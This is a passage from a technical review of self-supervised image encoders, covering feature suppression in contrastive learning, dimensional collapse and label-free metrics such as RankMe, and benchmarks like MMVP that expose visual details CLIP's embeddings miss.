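Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss without learning every shared feature, so suppression is not only a result of incomplete training. In their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, which makes it impossible to work out the feature from the embedding.

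Their proof uses the limit in which the number of negatives goes to infinity. Apart from a constant, InfoNCE then becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where f is the encoder, x and x⁺ are two views of one image, and x⁻ is a view of an unrelated image. Embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. The first term is zero when matching views always have the same embedding, and the second is smallest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere.

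Suppose each image has several independent features, each a point on a sphere of the same dimension and evenly spread across images. Suppose also that altering an image never hides these features. An encoder that outputs any one of them and suppresses the rest makes both terms as small as possible, so encoders that keep different features can all reach the lowest possible loss.

Real features don't fit these assumptions well. A digit has only ten values, so it cannot be spread evenly over a sphere. This is one explanation for why ten digit images left so much of the loss still to be reduced in the table above. The theorem also shows only that suppressing encoders are among the best solutions, not that training will find them.

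Robinson and colleagues therefore also trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images in which colour, shape and texture each take one of ten values. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss similarly tended to recognise digits better and objects worse. Seven is a small number for a correlation, but the Trifeature result alone is a good reason not to choose between encoders by their training loss.

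### Harder negatives trade one feature for another

If an encoder relies on colour, one remedy is to train it with negatives of the same colour as the anchor. Robinson and colleagues made the matching task harder by lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to negatives whose embeddings are most similar to the anchor's, and by sampling such negatives more often.

Both changes helped the encoder represent shape and texture on Trifeature, but made it worse at representing colour. A second theorem, under the same assumptions about features, explains why. If every image in a comparison has the same value of some feature, an encoder that minimises the loss must suppress that feature. In the digit example, when every photograph in a batch carries the same 7, the encoder has to learn about the objects, and encoding the 7 does nothing to lower the loss.

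Zhang and colleagues use the same effect but keep the old encoder. After ordinary training, they group the images by their embeddings and train a new encoder with negatives from the same group only. Images in a group tend to share whatever the first encoder learned, so the new one has to learn other features to tell them apart. After several rounds, they join the outputs of all the encoders. This preserves the earlier features, but every image has to pass through several encoders.

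### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues' own remedy, implicit feature modification, needs only one encoder. It moves each negative's embedding towards the view it is compared with and moves the match's embedding away, which weakens whatever features the encoder is currently using to separate them. The worst-case movement of size ε has a simple formula, so the method adds no noticeable computing cost. It subtracts ε from the match's similarity and adds ε to every negative's:

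$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so that the encoder learns new features without abandoning those it has.

In the digit example, with τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, a single tied negative adds 4.0 nats to the modified loss, compared with 0.69 in the original. Breaking a tie therefore reduces the loss by more, and it requires information about the object. But ties are still rare with 60,000 digit images, so the method may do little against a shortcut that identifies nearly every image.

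Averaged over three training runs on Trifeature, implicit feature modification improved the representation of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. This is the best evidence that the method does more than improve one feature at the expense of another. Zhang and colleagues object that this kind of training does not ensure that features already learned well are preserved.

The gains on real photographs were small. On 100 ImageNet categories, MoCo-v2's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting, averaged over five runs. Robinson and colleagues also tested the method on lung images from COPDGene, a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A linear model could explain 61.5% of the variation in a measure of lung function, up from 56.6%. Accuracy in predicting a breathlessness score rose from 50.4% to at most 50.6%. Not all the improvements were statistically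 significant.

A new loss can improve accuracy on photographs or scans for other reasons, so the improvement does not prove that the encoder had been suppressing a feature. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, observes that earlier work established suppression by manipulating the inputs, while later work has focused on changing the loss or the choice of negatives. Showing that an encoder loses a specific feature in ordinary data is harder than showing suppression in constructed examples.

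### A test on leukaemia patients

A paper from October 2026 applies the idea to a diagnosis where missing a subtle feature could be fatal. Acute promyelocytic leukaemia is a rare form of acute myeloid leukaemia that can cause deadly bleeding but responds well to prompt treatment. Under a microscope, its cells look much like those of related leukaemias. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace SimCLR's loss with

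$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{tr}\left[(\Sigma_W + \rho I)^{-1}\,\Sigma_B\right]$$

Σ_W measures how much the embeddings of two views of one image differ, Σ_B measures how much the average embeddings of different images differ, and ρ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In the simplest case, where the directions of the embedding do not interact, the expression inside the logarithm is a sum with one term per direction. Each term is the variation between images divided by the variation between views (plus ρ). A second feature can therefore add to the score even when the first already identifies every image, whereas in InfoNCE it would add almost nothing.

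The theoretical protection has limits. Wu and colleagues prove that, with whitened outputs and a clear gap in stability, the best encoder keeps only the most stable features, as in Luthra and colleagues' analysis of faces. If each of 60,000 equally common digit images could be identified in every view, the images would supply 59,999 uncorrelated and perfectly stable features. An encoder with 128 outputs would then score highest by using all 128 for the digit.

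The paper demonstrates suppression only in a simulation. Each of 10,000 simulated cases has two coordinates that distinguish two classes and 16 noise coordinates unrelated to the class. The noise changes little between views, so it helps to identify the individual case. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 58.00% with SimCLR's embeddings and 85.30% with those from the new loss. Guessing would score 50%. These figures come from a single run.

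For the leukaemia test, Wu and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on a public collection of white blood cell images, without using the labels. They then fine-tuned the whole network on 12,127 labelled cell images from 82 patients, 22 of whom had the promyelocytic form. They tested on 3,465 cell images from 24 other patients, half of whom had that form, and averaged the predictions for each patient's cells.

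| Pretraining | Patients classified correctly | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| New Fisher loss | 18 of 24 | 0.826 |
| VICReg | 17 of 24 | 0.799 |
| SimCLR | 16 of 24 | 0.715 |
| None (random starting weights) | 14 of 24 | 0.701 |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the promyelocytic form a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

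The new loss classified two more patients correctly than SimCLR and one more than VICReg. Having thousands of cell images adds little precision to this comparison, because cells from one patient share a diagnosis and tend to look alike. With 18 of 24 patients correct, a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is about 53% to 90%. Wu and colleagues report no intervals and describe the evidence as preliminary.

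The Fisher encoder also trained at a constant learning rate with a different optimiser from SimCLR and VICReg, so the methods differed in more than their losses. All the patients came from a single centre, so the result may not hold at hospitals with other microscopes or staining procedures.

The patient test has a more basic weakness as evidence about suppression, because Wu and colleagues do not identify any cell feature that SimCLR suppressed. Adjusting the whole network on labelled cells could also have restored features missing after pretraining. A more direct test would be to freeze the SimCLR and Fisher encoders before that step and probe both for specific features, such as the granules in a cell or the shape of its nucleus.

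## Embeddings that use only some of their dimensions

Dimensional collapse occurs when embeddings occupy a subspace with fewer dimensions than they have numbers. For example, if an encoder outputs three numbers per image and every embedding has the form (a, b, a + b), the third number adds no information, and all the embeddings lie on a plane. In complete collapse, which DINO's centring and sharpening guard against, every input gets the same embedding.

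Complete collapse is easy to notice because the encoder gives every input the same embedding, so a classifier can't tell them apart. Dimensional collapse is harder to notice because an encoder that leaves some dimensions unused may still classify photographs fairly well.

### Two ways that contrastive training loses dimensions

SimCLR pushes the embeddings of different images apart, but Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that these embeddings do not spread over every available dimension. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with a 128-dimensional projection head output, and calculated the covariance matrix of the outputs on the validation images. The matrix's singular values give the variance along 128 perpendicular directions. About 30 of these values had dropped to zero, according to Meta AI's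 *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022).

Jing and colleagues trace the collapse to two mechanisms, which they derive for simplified networks without nonlinear steps. One is strong augmentation. Suppose the encoder is a single matrix W that multiplies the input, and an alteration simply adds noise to the input. Under InfoNCE, training then changes W at the rate

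$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1$$

where Σ₀ measures how much different images vary and Σ₁ how much two views of one image vary, both weighted by the current similarities. If X stays fixed, the weight on a direction grows or shrinks as $e^{\mu t}$, where μ is the variation between images minus the variation between views. With values of 1 and 1.5, μ is −0.5, and by t = 10 the weight has shrunk to 0.7% of its starting value. The embedding no longer varies noticeably in that direction.

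The other mechanism needs no strong augmentation, only a second layer. Jing and colleagues show that two linear layers trained together tend to line up, so that each direction passes through a matched pair of singular values. If the two values in a pair are equal, both follow

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = c\,\sigma^3$$

where c is positive and depends on X. Take c = 1, and start one pair at 0.1 and another at 0.01. By t = 49, the larger value has reached 0.71, while the smaller has risen by only 0.5%. In a single layer with the same c, both would have grown by the same factor. Depth therefore exaggerates small differences in the starting weights, and the directions that start out weak contribute almost nothing to the embedding. This is an example of implicit regularisation, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training process and not from any term in the loss.

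### What the projection head protects

Those 128 numbers come from the projection head, which engineers normally discard. Downstream tasks use the encoder's own 2,048-number output instead. Jing and colleagues found that this output collapsed when they trained SimCLR without a head, but not when they trained it with one. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern across methods, with varying degrees of collapse after the head and none before it.

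If a linear head uses only a few directions, a simpler design might replace it. Jing and colleagues' method, DirectCLR, has no head. It applies the contrastive loss to a fixed part of the encoder's output and leaves the other dimensions out of the loss. Those dimensions still carry useful information because a shortcut connection gives them features from an earlier layer, which the loss does train.

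| Training on ImageNet | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimCLR, no head | 51.5% |
| SimCLR, linear head | 61.1% |
| DirectCLR, no head | 62.7% |
| SimCLR, two-layer nonlinear head | 66.5% |

DirectCLR beat the linear head, which supports the account of what a linear head does. But DirectCLR fell 3.8 points short of the nonlinear head that SimCLR normally uses. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear head prevents collapse.

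A collapsed output is not enough to identify the mechanism that caused it. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that an output direction can collapse even when the earlier layers use all their dimensions, because adjacent layers can be misaligned with each other or with the data.

### Effective rank and RankMe

Counting the singular values that are exactly zero is a poor way to measure collapse, since rounding errors can turn a zero into a tiny positive number. Effective rank avoids the need for a cut-off. Put the embeddings of N images in a matrix Z with one row per image, take its singular values σₖ, and divide each by their sum to get proportions pₖ. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these proportions:

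$$\mathrm{erank}(Z) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

For singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), each proportion is ¼, the entropy is ln 4, and the effective rank is 4. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.2. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed using this number to choose between self-supervised models when no labels are available. They trained 110 models with five methods, calculated RankMe from the projection head's outputs on about 25,600 training images, and tested the encoders on 11 datasets. Within a method, a higher rank generally went with higher accuracy, including on datasets the models had not trained on.

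They then used RankMe to choose settings such as the temperature and the learning rate. On average, the resulting encoders' accuracy was less than half a percentage point below that of encoders chosen with ImageNet labels. The gap was larger in some cases. When they trained SimCLR on photographs of species, the temperature chosen with RankMe gave 27.1% accuracy, compared with 28.6% for the best temperature.

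This result is useful for tuning a model without labels, but the test may have favoured RankMe. Garrido and colleagues deliberately varied settings that directly affect the rank, so rank probably explained more of the variation in accuracy than it would among models that differ in other ways. They also warn against using RankMe to compare different methods. Even among VICReg models, the most accurate one on a dataset of car types did not have the highest rank.

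Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) made a broader comparison in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, using 260 vision models and six datasets. Intrinsic dimension, which they estimated from each embedding's distances to its two nearest neighbours, predicted accuracy better than RankMe and the other measures. Every measure's reliability depended on the network's architecture and training objective.

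Results can also depend on how people use the encoder. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that larger text encoders substantially raised the RankMe of CLIP's image embeddings, and that linear-probe accuracy followed a similar pattern. But as the title indicates, a larger text encoder can make CLIP worse at zero-shot tasks, where it matches images to text without further training.

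### Why a high rank cannot show that a distinction is present

In the wildlife camera example, an encoder could output the last four binary digits of the frame number printed on each picture, with each digit written as +1 or −1. Over many frames, these four outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective rank is 4, the maximum, but they don't help distinguish deer from foxes. An encoder that repeats the same value in all four outputs, +1 for deer and −1 for foxes, separates the animals perfectly but has an effective rank of 1.

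Randomly shuffling a set of embeddings, so that each photograph gets another photograph's embedding, makes them useless for telling what is in a picture. But shuffling the rows of a matrix does not change its singular values, so the effective rank stays the same. The intrinsic dimension also stays the same if it is calculated over the whole set. Testing whether embeddings distinguish deer from foxes requires knowing which pictures show deer, and neither measure uses that information.

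A low rank is more informative than a high one because it limits what a linear probe can do. The probe's outputs are weighted sums of the embedding's numbers, so they cannot vary in more independent directions than the embedding does. A high rank removes this limit but doesn't measure what the extra directions encode. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) therefore treats low accuracy despite a reasonable effective rank as a separate failure from dimensional collapse.

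Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, observed rank rising during training while information fell. He generated images from three known factors, two controlling a pattern's shape and one its energy, and trained small encoders on them with LeJEPA, a recent method described below. At each saved checkpoint, he used linear readouts to measure how well the features predicted the factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this score rose and then dropped sharply, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose.

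The encoders had lost one particular combination of the three factors and kept the others. The drop also appeared with nonlinear probes, although some other readout might still recover the lost combination. In every affected run, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline. Choosing it would have lowered R², the share of variation that the readouts explain, by a median of 0.21. Choosing the last checkpoint would have lowered it by the same amount.

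The experiment used synthetic images and a reduced version of LeJEPA, so it does not show how often this happens with photographs. Three of ten runs declined with the recommended weight on LeJEPA's anti-collapse term. A masked autoencoder trained on the same images did not decline in any of ten runs.

### Preventing collapse

If the loss only penalizes differences between the embeddings of two views, an encoder that gives every input the same embedding has a loss of zero. Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove that this remains true when the encoder must also predict the features of hidden patches.

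Contrastive methods use negatives to keep the encoder from mapping every input to the same embedding, since a constant encoder would score matches and non-matches equally. This protection weakens as the embeddings become more alike, because once every negative is equally similar, the loss doesn't favor any direction for separating them. In small-scale tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, adding an explicit anti-collapse term to a method that already used negatives raised linear-probe accuracy from 51.6% to 55.0%.

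BYOL and SimSiam use a stop-gradient instead of negatives. It treats one view's embedding as a fixed target, so each update moves only the other view's embedding towards it. Both methods also add a small network to one side so that the two sides are not interchangeable. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) studies a related setup in which a network learns embeddings for both handwritten digits and their labels. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the loss kept decreasing and the label embeddings drew together. In the paper's model, this slow collapse is caused by a small fraction of images that the network cannot classify consistently. With a stop-gradient and one extra linear layer, the label embeddings stayed apart, though only in a single run of 200 epochs.

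DINO's slowly updated teacher does not by itself guarantee that training will avoid collapse. Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove that if the student settles on a collapsed solution, the teacher ends up there too, because its weights are a running average of the student's. The proof simplifies how the two networks interact and assumes that the student does settle, so it does not predict that DINO will collapse.

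Penalties on variance and covariance act on the embeddings directly. VICReg's variance penalty applies when one of the embedding's numbers barely changes between images, which rules out a constant output. An embedding could still repeat one varying number 128 times, so VICReg also penalises correlations between the numbers. Barlow Twins has a similar penalty on correlations. *Metric-Aware Principal Component Analysis (MAPCA)* (2026) points out that these penalties and whitening all push the embeddings towards equal variance in every direction.

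### LeJEPA's Gaussian target

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, go further and specify the whole distribution, arguing that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Part of their argument is that, for a fixed total variance, label noise affects a linear probe's weights least when the variance is divided equally among the dimensions. If two dimensions have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1, the total variance of the estimated weights is a third larger.

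LeJEPA enforces the target by projecting each batch of embeddings onto random directions and penalising any difference between the resulting one-dimensional distributions and a standard bell curve. This penalty, called SIGReg, replaces negatives, the stop-gradient and the teacher network. A large LeJEPA encoder reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe.

In practice, SIGReg can miss a severe collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 embeddings with 64 numbers each, confined to 32 dimensions, and adjusted them to lower the SIGReg penalty. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of these batches as isotropic. Although the batches were tuned to pass, training an encoder also lowers the same penalty. Embeddings from real LeJEPA training had far fewer effective dimensions than the target requires.

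Using more random directions does not help the test detect collapse, because batch size is the limit. When embeddings occupy only 48 of 64 dimensions, their spread varies across random directions with a variance of about 0.010. In a batch of 256, sampling noise produces a variance of about 0.008 even for a perfect Gaussian, so collapse is hard to tell apart from noise. In a batch of 1,024, the noise falls to 0.002, and the test correctly rejected the collapsed batches.

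Das and Chaudhari also dispute the Gaussian target. Balestriero and LeCun's result on bias is that any uneven distribution does worse on some task, but real tasks may not resemble that worst case. In a Gaussian cloud, an embedding's length is independent of its direction, whereas LeJEPA's loss for matching views favours shorter embeddings for ambiguous images. When Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and angles, accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories rose from 78.9% to 81.0%. Adding a penalty to make length and direction independent, as they are in a Gaussian, lowered it to 80.0%. The differences are modest and averaged over only three runs, but they suggest that moving closer to a Gaussian isn't always better.

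Even a perfectly Gaussian distribution of embeddings would not resolve the case of the deer and the fox. Shuffling the embeddings among the photographs would not change their distribution, so the Gaussian target controls how the embeddings spread out but not which features of an image they record.

### Comparison with supervised encoders

Training with labels also causes dimensional collapse, and may cause more of it than self-supervised learning does. A network trained to sort photographs into ten categories doesn't need to distinguish one dog from another, so it can give all dogs nearly the same embedding. Researchers call this neural collapse. If the collapse were total, the embeddings would be ten points spanning at most nine dimensions, and would contain nothing about a dog's breed, pose or surroundings. SimCLR, by contrast, trains a network to distinguish each photograph in a batch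 from all the others, including one dog from another.

In *Lifelong Representations*, Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence and conclude that self-supervised representations seem to have more effective dimensions than supervised ones and to preserve more of the variation within each class. They also describe a "tunnel effect" in supervised networks, where deeper layers compress the representation into fewer and fewer dimensions. The effect is worse with few classes, and it lowers accuracy on data unlike the training set.

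This evidence favours self-supervised encoders when the eventual task is unknown, since an encoder that represents all dogs alike is little help for identifying breeds later. But the extra dimensions may not hold the detail a task needs. SimCLR, for example, encoded digits pasted onto images and encoded the objects in them less well as a result.

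## Image pairs that CLIP embeds as nearly identical

If an encoder has lost a visual detail, two photographs that differ mainly in that detail should get almost the same embedding. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, January 2024) used this idea to search for gaps in CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. Most openly available vision-language models at the time used CLIP to encode images.

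### How the search works

The search needs a second encoder to identify which photographs look different. Tong and colleagues used DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They took photographs from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, and kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

For embeddings scaled to length 1, the similarity also fixes the distance between them:

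$$\lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(u,v)}$$

A pair of images qualifies if its embeddings are less than 0.32 apart in CLIP and more than 0.89 apart in DINOv2. Identical embeddings are 0 apart, and perpendicular ones are 1.41 apart.

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that CLIP's image embeddings lie on a shell that is not centred at zero. The embeddings therefore share a component that raises the cosine similarity of any two images, so a similarity of 0.95 is less remarkable than it sounds. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although they are perpendicular once the shared 5 is removed.

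The search misses any pair of photographs that DINOv2 also embeds as similar, so it can only find gaps that DINOv2 does not share. It may miss mirror images, because DINOv2's standard training recipe flips some of the views, and DINOv2's features have other defects too. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) describes a variant without a second encoder. The researchers looked through pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99 and picked out those that looked clearly different, so the list depends on which differences people notice.

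### Scores on the MMVP benchmark

Tong and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. They compiled these into the Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP) benchmark, which has 150 pairs and 300 questions, one for each photograph. Each question has two options, and the correct answer differs between the two photographs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

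Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right, since each mistake affects only one pair. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, got 38.7% of the pairs. Google's Gemini was the only other model above 25%. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that connects a CLIP encoder to a language model, scored 24.7%. These models date from late 2023, but the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families still fail on some spatial tasks.

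A model that scores below 25% on pairs may still do no worse than guessing on individual questions. One that always answers "left", for example, gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, tested a smaller LLaVA-1.5 and found that it answered 61.7% of the questions and 25.3% of the pairs correctly. This means it got both answers right for 38 pairs, one right for 109 and neither right for 3. In those 109 pairs, almost three quarters of the total, it gave the same answer for both photographs.

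The repeated answers could come from the encoder or from the language model. Tong and colleagues attributed them to the encoder, partly because GPT-4V's score barely changed when they swapped the two options (40.3%) or relabelled them from letters to numbers (37.3%). These tests make it unlikely that the order or labels of the options caused the failures, but a language model that makes too little use of the image would also fail in every version.

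### Nine kinds of visual detail

To see which details caused errors, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine patterns. They then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, which tests CLIP models without a language model. Each test has two images and two short descriptions, and the model must match both correctly. Each pattern has 15 tests, and guessing again gives 25%. Ten CLIP models with 428 million to 5 billion parameters scored from 19.3% to 39.3% overall.

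| Pattern | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 0% | 26.7% |
| Presence of specific features | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Text | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Position and relations | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| Counting | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| Structure | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| Viewpoint | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% |

Tong and colleagues concluded that larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. All ten models scored low on orientation, but finer comparisons are unreliable because each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair moves a score by 6.67 points. Two versions of the original CLIP that differ mainly in image resolution scored 53.3% and 20.0% on colour, a difference of five pairs. A score of 3 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48%, so a model with that score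 may be no worse than guessing.

Model size also predicted the overall score poorly. The model with 5 billion parameters scored 33.3%, while the best model had fewer than 1 billion. The models also differed in training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Vision-language models tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, both of which use a CLIP encoder, but only 0.31 with those of GPT-4V. These results would fit with models inheriting their encoder's gaps, but the correlations were also high for two closed Google models, Bard (0.79) and Gemini (0.72), and neither was known to use CLIP. Some patterns may be harder for any model. Nine points are also very few for a correlation, and the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about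 0.09 to 0.93.

### Why captions give little reward for such details

Encoding which way a dog faces barely lowers CLIP's training loss if captions seldom mention it. Even when a caption does, as in "a dog facing left on a lawn", the words "dog" and "lawn" are usually enough to identify the right image. The direction only matters if the same batch contains a similar dog facing the other way. Suppose one caption in 500 gives a direction, and one in 100 of those has such a counterpart in its batch. Each tie between two captions adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss for that example. Learning direction would then lower the average loss by 0.69/50,000, or about 0.000014 nats. The same reasoning applies to counting and position. In LAION-2B, a large web collection, spatial prepositions make up less than 0.22% of the data, according to earlier work that Li and colleagues cite.

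Captions mention colours more often than directions, which may be why the newer CLIP models did better on colour. But an encoder can usually match captions to images without learning which object has which colour. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the words "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" are enough to find the match, unless the batch also contains a blue cube with a red sphere. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, give a similar explanation for CLIP's failures at attribute binding, which means attaching each property to the right object.

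CLIP also tends to confuse things that look alike. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that, in tests with coloured shapes, CLIP most often confused pentagons with hexagons.

### Reading a small difference

A high cosine similarity does not prove that a detail is missing from an embedding. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the lists (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a similarity of 0.989. Subtracting the third number from the first gives −2 for one and 2 for the other, so a simple linear probe can separate them.

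*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with opposite labels can have enough else in common to justify high similarity. For example, two photographs of the same dog on the same lawn share nearly everything except the direction the dog faces.

Li and colleagues tested this on What'sUp, a set of photographs showing the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. They tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which use the same CLIP image encoder. They gave each model two photographs and two captions, and counted the pair as correct only if the model chose the right caption for both photographs.

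| Arrangement | Average similarity | CLIP, pairs correct | LLaVA-1.5, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (first set) | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| On or under | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% |
| Left or right (second set) | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% |
| In front or behind | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% |

The first row shows that a model can succeed on image pairs with nearly identical embeddings. Similarity also did not predict which arrangements would be hard for LLaVA-1.5, since its worst result came on pairs less similar than those in the first row.

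The experiment shows that the encoder's output as a whole contains the arrangement, but not whether CLIP's embedding of the whole image does. The similarities in the table come from that single embedding, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch features. Position could be easy to read from the patch features and still be missing from the whole-image embedding. Systems built like LLaVA-1.5 can therefore use the information, but a search engine that stores one CLIP embedding per image may not have access to it.

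Li and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing CLIP. They trained CLIP further on LLaVA-1.5's data, added captions with left and right swapped, and replaced its text encoder with a much larger language model. With the image encoder frozen, accuracy at telling left from right stayed close to chance or below it. They suspect that reducing each image and caption to one similarity score limits accuracy, but they did not train CLIP from scratch or try larger batches.

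Results on MMVP's own pairs were more mixed. Li and colleagues used a more lenient test, in which a model passes if, for example, it favours "open" more strongly for a butterfly with open wings than for one with closed wings. This cancels out any general preference for one answer. CLIP scored 64.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the models guessed whenever they could not detect the difference, CLIP detected it in about 28% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 in about 47%. Some failures on MMVP therefore occurred because the available information was not used. For the rest, the lenient test provides no evidence that the encoder captured the difference, although another way of reading the encoder might still find it.

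### Attaching colours to the right objects

Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP's whole-image embedding on computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours or other attributes swapped 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the dataset. The researchers then trained linear probes on the image embeddings, for example to predict the colour of the cube. These probes scored 95% to 99% on combinations that were not in their training data. Probes on the text embeddings scored 99% or more.

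The roughly 12% accuracy expected from random guessing among the eight possible attributes is too low a baseline, because a probe that knows which two colours are in the scene, but not which object has which, can still be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders' image embeddings scored 66%, far below probes on CLIP's. Accuracy on CLIP's image embeddings fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% in scenes with many.

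How can both embeddings contain the link between colour and object while matching fails? Write p for everything that a scene with a red cube and blue sphere has in common with its colour-swapped version. Suppose that p has length 1, and that the image encoder represents the two scenes as

$$p + 0.1e \quad\text{and}\quad p - 0.1e$$

where e is a direction at right angles to p. The two embeddings have a similarity of 0.98, but a linear probe can separate them by measuring e. If the text encoder marks the same distinction along a different direction f, at right angles to both, its captions become p + 0.1f and p − 0.1f. Each image then has a similarity of 0.99 to both captions, so CLIP can only guess. If the text encoder used e as well, the correct caption would score 1 and the wrong one 0.98.

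CLIP's embeddings are consistent with this. The directions that the probes used for images and for text had a similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues reduced the mismatch with LABCLIP, which multiplies the text embeddings by a single matrix. They trained the matrix on captions with swapped attributes and left both encoders unchanged. This raised the similarity to between 0.65 and 0.78, and accuracy at choosing the correct caption to between 94% and 97%.

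LABCLIP also improved results on real photographs. Accuracy rose from 63% to 82% on a test of relations between objects, and from 62% to 74% on a test with swapped words. Because the image embeddings stay the same, a search engine would not have to process its stored images again. Accuracy at classifying single objects fell slightly. LABCLIP did not improve spatial matching unless its training included spatial examples, which suggests that each kind of distinction needs its own training captions.

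*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that no CLIP-like space, with unit-length embeddings and cosine scores, can represent basic content correctly and also handle attribute binding, position or negation. The proof first shows that the ideal embedding of an image with two objects is the sum of the objects' embeddings, rescaled to length 1. If attributes add up in the same way, a red cube with a blue sphere gets the same embedding as a blue cube with a red sphere.

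In the proof, an ideal embedding is as similar as possible to the objects in the image and as dissimilar as possible to all others. Adding 0.1e in the example above slightly reduces that similarity but keeps the two scenes apart, and the cube and sphere can still score far higher than any absent object. Koishigarina and colleagues also retrained all of CLIP on their artificial scenes, and it then chose the correct caption every time, still by comparing single embeddings. Those scenes contain few objects and attributes, so the result does not refute the proof, but it suggests that the theorem describes a trade-off more than a barrier, at least in simple scenes.

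Kang and colleagues propose a method that keeps more information from each image. It compares every image patch with every caption token, arranges the similarities in a grid, and uses a small trained network to turn the grid into one score. They report better results than CLIP on a range of benchmarks, but the method needs the features of every patch, whereas CLIP needs only one embedding per image.

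### Giving the language model a second encoder

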